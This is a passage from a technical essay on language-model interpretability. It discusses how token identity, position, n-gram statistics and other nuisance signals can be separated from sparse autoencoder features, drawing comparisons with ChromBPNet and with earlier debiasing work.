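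Some of the features tracked position, measured from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. The sentence and paragraph features were most common before layer 10. The paragraph features ignored line breaks that the researchers had added purely as formatting, so they tracked more than newline characters. Sun and colleagues point out that position is useful to a model because predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence it is.

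The evidence that the model uses these features varies. Removing some dense features near the end of the network changed the model's confidence in its next-token predictions, so those features affect its output. For position, the evidence is mainly correlational. Retraining the SAE shows that the pattern is in the activations, but not that later layers use it or that it came from the language model's training. Testing whether it came from training would require a comparison with a randomly initialised model.

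For token identity, there is more direct evidence. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to one word and its close variants. They deleted such features one at a time by subtracting each one's contribution from the activation:

new activation = activation − f<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>

Here f<sub>i</sub> is how active feature i is and w<sub>i</sub> is its direction. They then measured the change in the model's score, or logit, for that feature's word as the next token. They tested 208 layers across seven full-depth combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers, deleting single-token features lowered the score significantly more than deleting other features of similar strength.

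Part of this is unsurprising, because they selected features whose directions resembled the model's own vector for the word. But the effect remained in eight of nine layers when they compared these features with others that resembled the vector as closely. The average effects were modest. With one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the score fell by 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 lowers the word's odds against any other given word by about 23%.

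Deleting early features had little effect on the word's final score, but it disrupted later layers about seven times as much in total as deleting late features with the same SAEs. The effect on the output alone therefore understates the importance of early features. Correcting for nuisance signal in an early layer could also change much of the computation in later layers.

The results also depended on the SAE family. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, deletions in 92% to 100% of layers had a significant effect on at least one later layer. With LlamaScope, the figure was 31% to 34%, and in 96% to 98% of cases the word stayed close to its original rank among the model's predictions in the same layer. Other features apparently compensated for the deleted ones.

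Cho and colleagues attribute this mainly to how each family of SAEs was trained. But they used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other two only on Gemma models, so the models may explain some of the difference. Even within Gemma, deleting BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more than deleting GemmaScope features for the same tokens, so the choice of SAE affects whether the model appears to need a word feature.

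These deletions show that models use single-token features to predict words, but Cho and colleagues did not measure whether models need those features for reasoning. Ma and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they added three of their supposed reasoning features, at twice their highest observed strength, while Gemma 3 12B answered test questions. They summarise the effects as minimal changes or losses in accuracy, but two of the features cut the model's score on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6% and 20.2%. These drops might mean that the features matter for reasoning, or only that adding any direction at that strength would damage the model.

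### What removing "wait" would reveal and hide

Wang and colleagues use two sentences to illustrate the difference between the word "wait" and backtracking, a meaning it can carry. "Please wait by the entrance" contains only the word, while "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without it. A hypothetical feature might have an activation of 6 at "wait" in the first sentence, 9 at "wait" in a reasoning trace where the model backtracks, and 0 throughout the second sentence.

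If we rank the examples by activation, this looks like a feature for the word "wait". We then subtract the feature's average response to that token in ordinary text. The average is close to 6, because "wait" there mostly means waiting for something, such as a bus. This leaves about 0 for the entrance example and 3 for the reasoning trace, so the feature carries some information about backtracking beyond the identity of the token. It still isn't a general backtracking feature, because its activation is 0 for the blocked route.

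The choice of text used to compute the average matters for the same reason that ChromBPNet needs clean background regions. If the text is reasoning traces where nine in ten uses of "wait" signal backtracking, the average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7. Subtracting it leaves only 0.3 for backtracking and −2.7 for the entrance. The difference between them is still 3, but a search for strongly active features would miss the backtracking because the subtraction removed most of its signal.

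Even with the right average, the subtraction could hide a cause. Once a language model has written "wait", that word is part of the input for every later step, and it may make the model more likely to look for a mistake. The word would then start the process that leads to backtracking, but after the subtraction, a researcher would see the model change course for no visible reason.

To test whether writing "wait" makes a model backtrack, one could cut a trace just after the word, replace it with something neutral, and let the model continue. If the model stops backtracking, the word helped cause it. If it backtracks just as often, the decision probably came earlier, and "wait" was a sign of it.

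The word "wait" is nuisance signal for a monitor that should notice a change of plan in any wording, and a feature that depends on the word will miss cases. But the word may also explain why the model changed its plan, which matters to someone studying that question. Researchers would therefore have to build a separate nuisance model of language for each question and keep what it removes, because another question may depend on it.

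## What happens when a language model is trained alongside a frozen nuisance model?

In 2019, two groups working on text classifiers arrived at nearly the same design as ChromBPNet. Each trained a weak model on the nuisance signal, froze it, trained a stronger model alongside it, and then used the stronger model alone.

Their main task was natural language inference, where a classifier predicts whether one sentence implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Datasets for this task contain shortcuts. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, explain that the people paid to write contradictions often negated the first sentence, so the word "not" became a sign of contradiction. Word overlap is another shortcut. A classifier that has learned to associate shared words with entailment will predict that "The doctor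 visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor".

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) trained their nuisance model on the same examples as the main model but limited its input to the shortcut, such as how many words the sentences share. ChromBPNet instead gives its bias model the full DNA sequence but trains it only on background regions. Both methods add the two models' log-probabilities during training, and the main model gets little training signal where the frozen model is already right.

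### When the shortcut and the signal are independent

Write b for the shortcut, s for everything else in the example, and y for the label. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | b, s) ∝ p(y) p(b, s | y)

Now assume that b and s are independent given the label. Among contradictions, for instance, pairs with "not" would otherwise have to resemble pairs without it. Then p(b, s | y) splits into p(b | y) p(s | y), and applying Bayes' rule to each factor gives

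p(y | b, s) ∝ p(y | b) p(y | s) / p(y)

Suppose the three labels are equally common. The word "not" alone suggests probabilities of 0.2 for entailment, 0.2 for neither and 0.6 for contradiction, while the rest of the example suggests 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each label gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, which rescale to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so entailment is the most probable label despite the "not". p(y) makes no difference when the labels are equally common, and Clark and colleagues leave it out.

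Freezing the nuisance model fixes p(y | b). The main model then fits the data best when its output is proportional to

p(y | b, s) / p(y | b)

If the independence assumption holds, this ratio equals p(y | s) / p(y), which does not depend on the shortcut b. If the assumption fails, the ratio still depends on b, so the main model must also use information about b for the combined prediction to be correct.

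Clark and colleagues built a dataset to show how a main model can compensate for a nuisance model's errors. They put a token at the start of the second sentence that usually named the correct label, and a flag at the end. When the flag was 0, the token was right 90% of the time, and when the flag was 1, the token was random. The nuisance model saw the token but not the flag, so it favored the label the token named even when the token was random. The main model learned to offset this by giving that label a lower probability when the flag was 1. Used alone on those examples, it gave the label an average probability of 22.5%. A model that ignored the token would have given it 33%.

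To prevent this, Clark and colleagues let the main model set a weight g(x) on the nuisance model's log-probabilities for each example. On the flag dataset, the weight fell to almost zero when the token was random, and the label named by the token got 34.5%. On other tasks, the main model tended to set the weight close to zero for every example, which lets it learn the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty to increase the nuisance model's contribution.

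### Better on shifted tests, usually worse on ordinary ones

These researchers could test the main model alone, which Pampari and colleagues could not do without an enzyme that has no preferences. In HANS, a test set for natural language inference, every pair has full word overlap, so overlap cannot help a classifier tell the labels apart. Clark and colleagues also used a reading test with added sentences that resemble the question but don't answer it, and a trivia test about locations, a kind of question they had left out of training. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after correction:

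| Task | Correction | Shifted test | Ordinary test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference (BERT) | Product | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Reading | Product | 42.5 → 47.2 | 80.6 → 78.6 |
| Reading | Learned weight and penalty | 42.5 → 51.8 | 80.6 → 75.9 |
| Trivia | Product | 41.2 → 44.4 | 59.3 → 60.0 |
| Trivia | Learned weight and penalty | 41.2 → 47.8 | 59.3 → 57.7 |

The losses on ordinary tests are expected, because the shortcuts do predict the labels there. The gains from the learned weight are probably somewhat inflated, because Clark and colleagues used the shifted test sets to choose the penalty's strength. For BERT, a pretrained language model, giving less weight to examples that the nuisance model got right worked better than the product, scoring 69.2 on HANS.

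He and colleagues tried several nuisance models for inference, including one that used handmade features such as word overlap. With BERT as the main model, training with this one raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 7.8 to 70.9 on HANS pairs that use the same words in a different order and are not entailments. Ordinary accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

Another nuisance model received all the words in both sentences but not their order, which is enough to learn a good deal about meaning. It reached 66.1% accuracy by itself. Training a simple word-matching classifier alongside it lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 72.2% to 56.3%. The nuisance model had captured useful signal and left less for the classifier to learn, much as a ChromBPNet bias model does when it learns part of CTCF's footprint.

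He and colleagues also point out that the method cannot work if a shortcut predicts every training label perfectly, because the nuisance model then leaves nothing for the main model to learn. The training data must include some examples where the shortcut fails, just as ChromBPNet needs regions where enzyme bias and regulation do not coincide.

### The shortcut inside the corrected model

A model may still represent a shortcut that it no longer relies on for its predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT classifiers with and without correction in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They froze each classifier and trained a linear probe on its activations to detect the shortcut, for example whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

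Accuracy alone can hide how difficult the shortcut is to extract, so they also measured compression, which compares two ways of sending the probe's labels to someone who already has the activations. It is the number of bits needed without using the activations, divided by the number needed when a probe learns from the activations as the labels arrive. A value of 1 means the activations don't help, and a higher value means the shortcut is easier to extract.

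The results for word overlap on MNLI, a large inference dataset, include a version with a frozen nuisance model, the closest match to ChromBPNet:

| Classifier | Compression | Score on HANS pairs with misleading overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT before training on the task | 1.9 | – |
| Trained without correction | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product, frozen nuisance model | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| Product, both models trained together | 4.2 | 73.1 |
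| Less weight on shortcut examples, both trained together | 4.9 | 74.0 |

Every correction improved the predictions but also made the shortcut easier to extract from the classifiers' activations. Extraction became easier still when Mendelson and Belinkov increased the strength of the last method. Compression on nine other linguistic properties hardly changed, so the activations had not become much more informative in general.

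The evidence is weaker for the frozen version. Its compression rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, and the latter figure varied by about 0.3 between training runs. Better predictions correlated positively with easier extraction in six of seven comparisons across datasets and shortcuts, but each comparison covered only six to eight models. On SNLI, another inference dataset, two corrections improved the predictions even though they made overlap harder to extract than ordinary training did.

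A later paper, *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), found the same pattern on three datasets. All the existing methods it tested made shortcuts easier to extract, but its own method, DCT, made them harder.

The ratio derived earlier suggests one reason for the pattern. If the shortcut and the signal are not independent, the main model has to detect the shortcut to correct for it. Mendelson and Belinkov also note that the extra information may be useful, because a model needs to represent "not" to understand negation.

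If the finding carries over to larger models, correcting the output may not remove the nuisance signal from the activations, which sparse autoencoders and probes take as input. A feature for word overlap could be just as prominent after correction as before.

The checks on ChromBPNet would not detect this either, because motif searches, marginal footprints and comparisons between enzymes all test only the residual model's outputs or attributions. The hidden layers could still encode Tn5's preferred sequence if later layers ignored it or cancelled it out. That would do no harm to a biologist reading attributions, but it would mislead someone who interpreted the hidden layers directly.

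BERT had also learned much about language before correction began, whereas the residual model starts from random weights. A language model trained from scratch alongside a nuisance model would be a closer comparison.

### Word frequency as a frozen term

The simplest nuisance model for next-word prediction ignores the context and predicts each word at its overall frequency. A language model can include it by adding a fixed number to each word's score in the last layer, though many models have no such numbers. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, set these numbers to the logarithms of the word frequencies before training translation models. The prediction then becomes a product:

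p(word | context) ∝ exp(contextual score) × frequency

The added numbers were free to change, but they barely moved during training. This was also true when they started at zero, so those models must have stored word frequency elsewhere in their weights. Giving a model a separate place for frequency was therefore not enough to make it store frequency there. On five of six datasets, starting from the word frequencies gave translations that were as good or better.

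Meister and colleagues then removed the added numbers from the trained models. An ordinary model tends to give correct words higher probabilities when they are common than when they are rare. In the models that had started from word frequencies, this trend reversed. The researchers took this as evidence that the rest of the network might specialise in aspects of language other than frequency.

The arithmetic would produce a reversal anyway. The contextual part has to learn p(word | context) divided by the word's frequency. If the context makes a word 50% likely, this ratio is 10 for "the", which makes up 5% of all text, and 50,000 for "giraffe", which makes up 0.001%. Removing the frequency term therefore leaves scores that favour rare words. These scores measure how much the context raises a word's probability, which may be what a researcher wants, but they still vary with frequency.

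### Learning what an n-gram model misses

A stronger nuisance model also uses the last few words. An n-gram model counts which words follow each short sequence in a large collection of text and predicts from those counts. Neural language models learn much of this. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), their predictions first reflect word frequencies, then pairs of words, then longer sequences of up to at least five words. The paper also cites Nguyen's finding that n-gram rules can reproduce 68% to 79% of a model's top predictions, although that method picks the best rule for each word separately.

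Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *N-gram Is Back*, trained neural networks to predict what an n-gram model misses. They fixed a model based on sequences of up to five words and added its log-probabilities, multiplied by a constant α, to the network's scores:

p(word | context) = softmax(network scores + α log p<sub>n-gram</sub>)

This applies ChromBPNet's profile rule to text instead of DNA, except that the n-gram model stays attached after training. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the n-gram model alone scored 116.4 and a GPT-2 network alone scored 22.2. Combining the two by multiplying their probabilities gave 21.3, while averaging the probabilities gave 60.2.

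Li and colleagues also trained one network on five kinds of text, including law and film subtitles, with a different n-gram model for each kind. Average perplexity was 35.3, compared with 40.9 for a single ordinary network and 34.4 for networks fine-tuned separately on each kind. This suggests that the n-gram models captured some of what distinguishes legal text from subtitles, leaving less for the network to learn.

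In translation, the best average result came from reducing α to zero over the first 10,000 training steps. But the network then has to learn the n-gram patterns itself, which defeats the purpose of separating them out.

The independence assumption is also hard to defend for text. For example, when the next word is "bank", the topic is correlated with whether the previous word is "central", because banks in articles about interest rates are often central banks, while those in articles about fishing are usually riverbanks. Multiplying the evidence from the previous word and the topic would count some of it twice, even if the n-gram model's counts were right, so the network has to learn a correction that depends on both.

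Li and colleagues hoped that the n-gram model would make the network's decisions easier to understand, but left that to future work. Their gains were also small where data were plentiful. On a large English–German dataset, the gain was 0.15 points on BLEU, the standard translation score.

### Lookup tables inside large models

Since then, developers have built n-gram lookup into much larger models, mainly to save computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepSeek's version, Engram. At two layers, Engram uses the last two and the last three tokens to look up vectors in a large table. The model multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1, depending on how well the result fits the current activation, and adds it to that activation. DeepSeek's released model *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses Engram, with 196 billion parameters in the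 lookup modules. *NGM* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Engram differs from ChromBPNet in nearly every way that matters for separation. Its table trains together with the rest of the model, adds to activations in the middle of the network, and stays in the model after training. Nothing in the training controls whether the table or the other layers learn a given pattern, but Cheng and colleagues examined what the other layers do.

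Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in an Engram table. Predictions read from the early layers were closer to the final prediction in the Engram model than in the ordinary one. The Engram model's activations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model. They conclude that, with the table, the early layers don't have to assemble familiar phrases. In an earlier study they cite, a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to "Diana, Princess of Wales".

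This is the best evidence here that built-in n-gram lookup changes what the other layers do. But the comparison of layers used only the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, and it doesn't show that features in those layers depend less on particular tokens.

Switching off the table after training left 29% to 44% of the original scores on factual questions, and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Some of the damage may come from running the model in a state it wasn't trained in. But the larger drop on factual questions suggests that the table held many of the model's facts about named people and places. Subtracting n-gram patterns as nuisance signal could remove this knowledge too.

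A model can also learn to ignore its table. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, trained two models with Engram-style tables, and in both the gates closed during training. Deleting the 1.77 billion-parameter table from the larger model changed its loss by less than 0.001. The models also had short convolutions over four tokens, which could have learned local patterns without the table. Vollmer found that the intended optimiser had never run, so the result may not apply to other models. But something similar happened when Clark and colleagues let the main model set the nuisance model's weight.

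In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) used a frozen table instead. They counted sequences of up to six tokens in the training text and stored the most frequent next tokens for each sequence. At every position, the software looks up these candidates, averages their vectors, weighted by count, and adds the result to the model's input. An ordinary model would need 46% to 89% more computation to reach the same loss. Although the table is frozen, nothing restricts how the network uses its information, so the network's activations may well contain more n-gram information than they would without the table.

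Magnusson and colleagues also tried combining the n-gram predictions with the network's predictions at the output, which is closer to ChromBPNet. Doing this throughout pretraining improved predictions no more than adding the n-gram predictions to a finished model. ChromBPNet's bias model did not improve accuracy either, but it changed which motifs the residual model relied on. To find out whether the same happens in a language model, researchers would have to compare the features of networks trained with and without the n-gram predictions, not just their scores.

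## Can token identity and position be separated out before features are read?

Researchers usually want to explain a language model that is already trained, so they cannot train it alongside a nuisance model. They can still build a nuisance model into the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) adds a table with one learned vector for each token, so that the SAE's dictionary need not use features to record which token is present.

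### Why common tokens fill the dictionary

An SAE trains on activations from ordinary text. Each activation depends on the current token and everything before it, so most activations occur only once. Those that repeat come at the start of a text, where there is little context to vary. If a thousand training sequences begin with "The", the SAE receives the same vector a thousand times. Dooms and Wilhelm found that some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Training minimises the average error, so the SAE reconstructs the most frequent activations best.

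Further into a text the context varies, but an activation still resembles the one its token produces alone. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the last-token activations of about 38,000 prompts with the context-free activation of every token in the vocabulary. At every layer of every model they tested, the closest match was the last token itself more than 20% of the time, ignoring capitals and spaces. For one of these models, Gemma 2B, the comparison covered about 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full activation.

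They then examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. These SAEs reconstructed common tokens with less error than rare ones, and with fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They judged more than half of the first 21 features at layer 8 to be uninteresting, including features for "told", "example" and "recipe". About 24% of the features at that layer did not respond to any single token on its own. Some of these stayed inactive even for the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and they seemed more related to meaning.

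But the number of token features depends heavily on the definition. Cho and colleagues searched the same set of SAEs and found only 364 single-token features among 294,912, or about 0.1%. (They report 1.48% because they divide by the number of features in one layer.) Of the 364, 91% were in the first layer. A feature qualified if the same complete word appeared in at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations and its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below the strongest. A feature that responds equally strongly to every "told" would seem to fail the second condition. Loosening the thresholds and allowing word fragments raised the count to 7,171. Dooms and Wilhelm's figures also include features that several related tokens share, so they estimate how much of the dictionary is used for token statistics, not how many features detect one word.

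### A vector for every token

In an ordinary SAE, an encoder turns the activation a into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Dooms and Wilhelm add one more term, w<sub>t</sub>, the table's vector for the current token t:

f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(a − b) + c)

reconstruction = W<sub>dec</sub> f + b + w<sub>t</sub>

The matrices W<sub>enc</sub> and W<sub>dec</sub> and the constants b and c are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Dooms and Wilhelm start each table vector at half the activation that its token produces with only a start-of-text marker before it. They halve the encoder's starting weights to match, then train everything together. The table's learning rate is up to 100 times the dictionary's, because each table vector changes only when its token appears.

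At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with a table matched the reconstruction error of ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of the features in the SAEs with a table responded to any single token presented alone. These SAEs also reached the ordinary SAE's final error 6 to 10 times sooner in training.

For a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose:

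| SAE | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.6% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| With token table | 4.5% | 5.5% | 12.1% |

These SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens, compared with about 300 million in the main GPT-2 experiment, so neither kind had finished improving.

Dooms and Wilhelm also scored the complexity of features by hand, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Adding a table raised the average from 1.1 to 2.9 for a standard SAE, and from 1.7 to 3.0 for a top-k SAE, which keeps only the k strongest features. But they scored just 20 features per SAE and warn that the scores are preliminary. RES-JB also reached 2.5 without a table.

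Most of the remaining features were still local. Of the first 25 or so features from a top-k SAE with a table, one followed a theme, film plots, and many of the others responded to word pairs, parts of words or nearby punctuation. This is unsurprising because the table covers only single tokens, and common pairs took up even more of the RES-JB dictionary. Similarly, ChromBPNet's one-filter bias model was too simple for Tn5. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest tables for longer sequences as a next step.

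Some of the improvement could also come from size, because the table adds 50,257 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288. A reader commenting on a longer post, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, asked for a comparison with an ordinary SAE of the same total size. The closest test compared an SAE with a table and 6,144 features to an ordinary SAE with 49,152 features. The SAE with the table reconstructed better, although the ordinary one was improving slightly faster when training stopped at 130 million tokens. About a quarter of the ordinary SAE's features resembled table vectors, so a large enough SAE learns many of them without the table.

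### How the table differs from ChromBPNet's bias model

| | ChromBPNet | SAE with a token table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What trains the nuisance model | Background regions | The same text that trains the dictionary |
| Is it frozen? | Yes, before the main model trains | No |
| How the two parts combine | Adding logits for the profile | Adding vectors |
| What the main model receives | All the DNA, including the enzyme's preferred sequences | The full activation, including token identity |
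| Search for lost signal in the nuisance model | Motif search before use | None |

Training the table and dictionary together changes what each of them learns. If the dictionary is held fixed, the squared error is smallest when

w<sub>t</sub> = average of (a − b − W<sub>dec</sub> f) over all occurrences of t

In other words, the table learns the average of what the dictionary leaves unexplained, while the dictionary adapts to the table in turn.

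A table vector for "told" would reduce the reconstruction error as well as a dictionary feature for "told" would. But only a few features can be active at once, and the table vector doesn't count toward that limit. Training therefore tends to move anything that can be predicted from the token alone into the table.

The token table can also absorb meaning. Suppose that "bank" refers to money nine times out of ten and to a river otherwise. The SAE can activate fewer features by storing the money meaning in the table vector for "bank" and using a feature only to replace it with the river meaning. A researcher looking at the active features would then find none for money when "bank" has its most common meaning. This follows from how the SAE is trained, but Dooms and Wilhelm did not test how often it happens.

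The division between table and dictionary also depends on where training starts. The developers tracked the fraction of each token's context-free activation that the table supplied. According to their post, this fraction could settle at about 0.3 in one run, while in another that began from a different value it rose towards 0.5 and errors were lower. A ChromBPNet model with an unfrozen bias model would have the same problem.

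Freezing the table also has a drawback, which the developers found by accident. Dooms and Wilhelm note that, because of human error, the standard SAE with a table did not learn its table in their main comparison. In the discussion of the post, one of the developers describes a bug that left the tables at their starting values in another set of runs. Those SAEs reconstructed less well than SAEs with learned tables.

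One reason may be that a token without context is a poor control, much as naked DNA is. It contains only the nuisance signal, but the language model processes a word at the start of a text differently from the same word in mid-sentence. When the developers tried to identify the last token of long prompts by finding the most similar vector, the learned table vectors gave the right token 88% to 98% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 35% to 77% for the context-free activations. Averaging each token's activations over ordinary text would fix the mismatch, but it would also bring back some of the token's meaning, such as the association of "bank" with money.

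The encoder's access to the token was a deliberate choice. A reader suggested subtracting the table vector before the encoder as well:

f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(a − b − w<sub>t</sub>) + c)

The developers replied that they had already trained some SAEs with the token directions removed from the encoder. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally activates on each of the words "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in that name. Without the token directions, such features tended not to activate directly, which made them harder to interpret.

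Access to the nuisance signal is not necessarily a flaw, since ChromBPNet's residual model also receives the full DNA sequence. But biologists interpret that model through its contribution to the corrected output, while researchers usually label an SAE feature by the text that activates it. If the encoder's input still contains token identity, a feature can activate because of the word "wait" even if its direction adds something other than the word to the reconstruction.

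The largest gap is that nobody knows how much meaning the table absorbs, because Dooms and Wilhelm leave a closer study of it to future work. It would be safer to analyse the table alongside the dictionary than to throw it away, both because of this uncertainty and because the model uses many token features to predict words. One reader of the post thought this would also help with analysing circuits. If a later component depends on a table vector, it must be using information about the current token, provided that the vector contains nothing else.

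### Subtracting the average effect of position

Position is easier to isolate than token identity, because researchers know it exactly and can average over everything else. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation h at position t of text c into four parts:

h = μ + pos<sub>t</sub> + ctx<sub>c</sub> + remainder

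Here μ is the average of all activations, pos<sub>t</sub> is the average at position t across texts minus μ, and ctx<sub>c</sub> is the average across text c minus μ. Subtracting pos<sub>t</sub> removes the average effect of position.

This works well only if position has a similar effect in every text. Imagine activations that are single numbers, from two texts with two positions each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
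| --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | 9 | 5 |
| Text B | 5 | 5 |

The overall average is 6 and the position averages are 7 and 5, so pos is +1 for the first position and −1 for the second. Subtracting pos leaves 8 and 6 for text A, and 4 and 6 for text B. Text A keeps half of its positional effect, and text B, which had none, now has one.

Position also has to be unrelated to content. If most of the texts open with a title, the average at the first few positions includes whatever titles have in common, and subtracting the average removes that too. Cutting the sequences from random places in longer documents would help.

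Song and Zhong applied the split to 6,400 sequences. In GPT-2, the positional part formed a smooth spiral in about 11 of the 768 dimensions. Its size relative to the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input. Llama 2, like many newer models, rotates vectors by position inside its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Newer models may therefore have much less positional signal to subtract.

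The positional and context parts were nearly at right angles in GPT-2, with an average similarity of 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for random directions. The average similarity was 0.19 in Llama 2, so subtracting position there might also remove a little context.

Song and Zhong also found a smooth positional pattern in BLOOM when they gave it random tokens. These tokens are a rough counterpart to ChromBPNet's background regions because they have positions but almost no meaning. Researchers could calculate the position averages from random tokens, although the model might process position differently in real text.

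At the input to GPT-2's first layer, token identity and position can be separated exactly, because each activation is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. An SAE for GPT-2 small trained on these sums learned about 50 positional features out of 24,576, almost entirely separate from its token features. The first few positions had their own features, while features for later positions covered ranges. The SAE was trained on sequences of 128 tokens and failed on longer ones, where positional features activated in the wrong places and a feature for arrows responded to the word fragment "leep". Subtracting the known position vectors first would have avoided this, but in later layers attention mixes position with content, so there is no exact vector to subtract.

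The averages also miss positions that depend on the structure of the text. The 40th token may begin a sentence in one text and end one in another, so averaging all the 40th tokens mixes the two cases. Sun and colleagues found a dense feature at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B that is active at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. Subtracting a fixed vector for each position would not remove this feature, and removing the whole feature might also remove information about the paragraph's subject.

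Song and Zhong's most useful application keeps the positional part instead of discarding it. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens from their activations h and h′:

score = h<sup>T</sup> W h′

Writing each activation as a positional part plus everything else splits the attention score into four terms: position with position, position with content, content with position, and content with content. In GPT-2, the position-with-position term accounted for attention to neighbouring tokens. The content-with-content term dominated in induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "Mr Dursley ... Mr", these heads match the second "Mr" to the first and raise the probability of "Dursley", so they were comparing tokens rather than looking back a fixed distance. If Song and Zhong had subtracted position first, they could still have explained this matching, but not the attention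 to neighbouring tokens.

Position can be essential to the answer. In "352 + 417 =", a digit's position determines whether it stands for units, tens or hundreds. When Song and Zhong trained a small network on addition, its positional pattern was jagged instead of smooth. Removing position from this network as a nuisance could remove part of the arithmetic.

### Separating what lasts from what changes

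Token tables and position averages both use labels that the researcher can read directly from the text. Topic, speaker and plot have no such labels, but they tend to last longer than a single word. Three recent methods use this persistence to divide activations, and all three treat the lasting part as something to study rather than as nuisance.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves 20% of an SAE's features for high-level information. Training pushes these features to have similar values at neighbouring tokens and different values in other texts. Without the second condition, they could satisfy the first by staying constant. The reserved features first reconstruct the activation on their own, and the other 80% then help reconstruct what remains. ChromBPNet uses the opposite order, modelling the nuisance signal, enzyme bias, first.

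Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They tested the SAEs on exam questions, using simple classifiers to predict the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The new SAEs did better than ordinary ones on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. Their reconstruction was nearly as good as that of ordinary SAEs.

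The ablations show that the researcher's choices, rather than the data, set the boundary between meaning and syntax. Reserving half the features instead of a fifth raised accuracy on the question by 9 percentage points but lowered it on part of speech by 8. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, not just the previous one, raised the first by 11 points and lowered the second by 10.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, subtract the predictable part before extracting any sparse features. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention to predict the current activation x<sub>t</sub> from earlier ones. An SAE then encodes what is left:

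x<sub>t</sub> = predictable part + new part

new features = σ(D<sup>T</sup>(x<sub>t</sub> − predictable part))

Here D is the dictionary and σ keeps only the strongest features. The current activation also helps determine which earlier activations are used, so the prediction isn't based only on the past.

Of the SAE methods, Temporal Feature Analysis is the closest in form to subtracting a nuisance prediction. It subtracts what the context implies about the current activation, which is nearly the opposite of subtracting a token table, since the table contains what the current token implies without its context. In children's stories, the part predicted from context stayed similar within an event and changed between events. In chats, it separated the user from the assistant. The part left after subtraction resembled ordinary SAE features and was easy to label with short descriptions such as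 "university" or "slang".

Discarding the predictable part as nuisance would therefore remove information about the plot while keeping information about individual words. But researchers who keep the predictable part cannot read it feature by feature, as they would an SAE, because it is dense, meaning that many dictionary directions can be active at once.

The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by size, but on its own it explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained 64% to 66%. Variance measures departures from the average, so much of the predictable part may be a nearly constant component that all activations share. At a deep layer of a Llama model, the predictable part did not dominate even by size. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context they no longer need to choose the next token.

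When trained together, the two parts competed to reconstruct the activation, as with the token table. The new part did most of the reconstruction at first, and the predictable part usually did most of it later. With Llama, however, the new part often became dominant again and made the prediction useless, until Lubana and colleagues changed how the SAE selected its features. They suggest that a more principled solution would be to train the predictable part to reconstruct the activation by itself and the new part to reconstruct only what remains. Freezing the predictor before training the SAE would go further and be close to ChromBPNet's design.

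Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, don't decide in advance which features should last. Each feature j has a learned memory λ<sub>j</sub> between 0 and 0.999, which determines how its state h<sub>j</sub> carries over from one token to the next:

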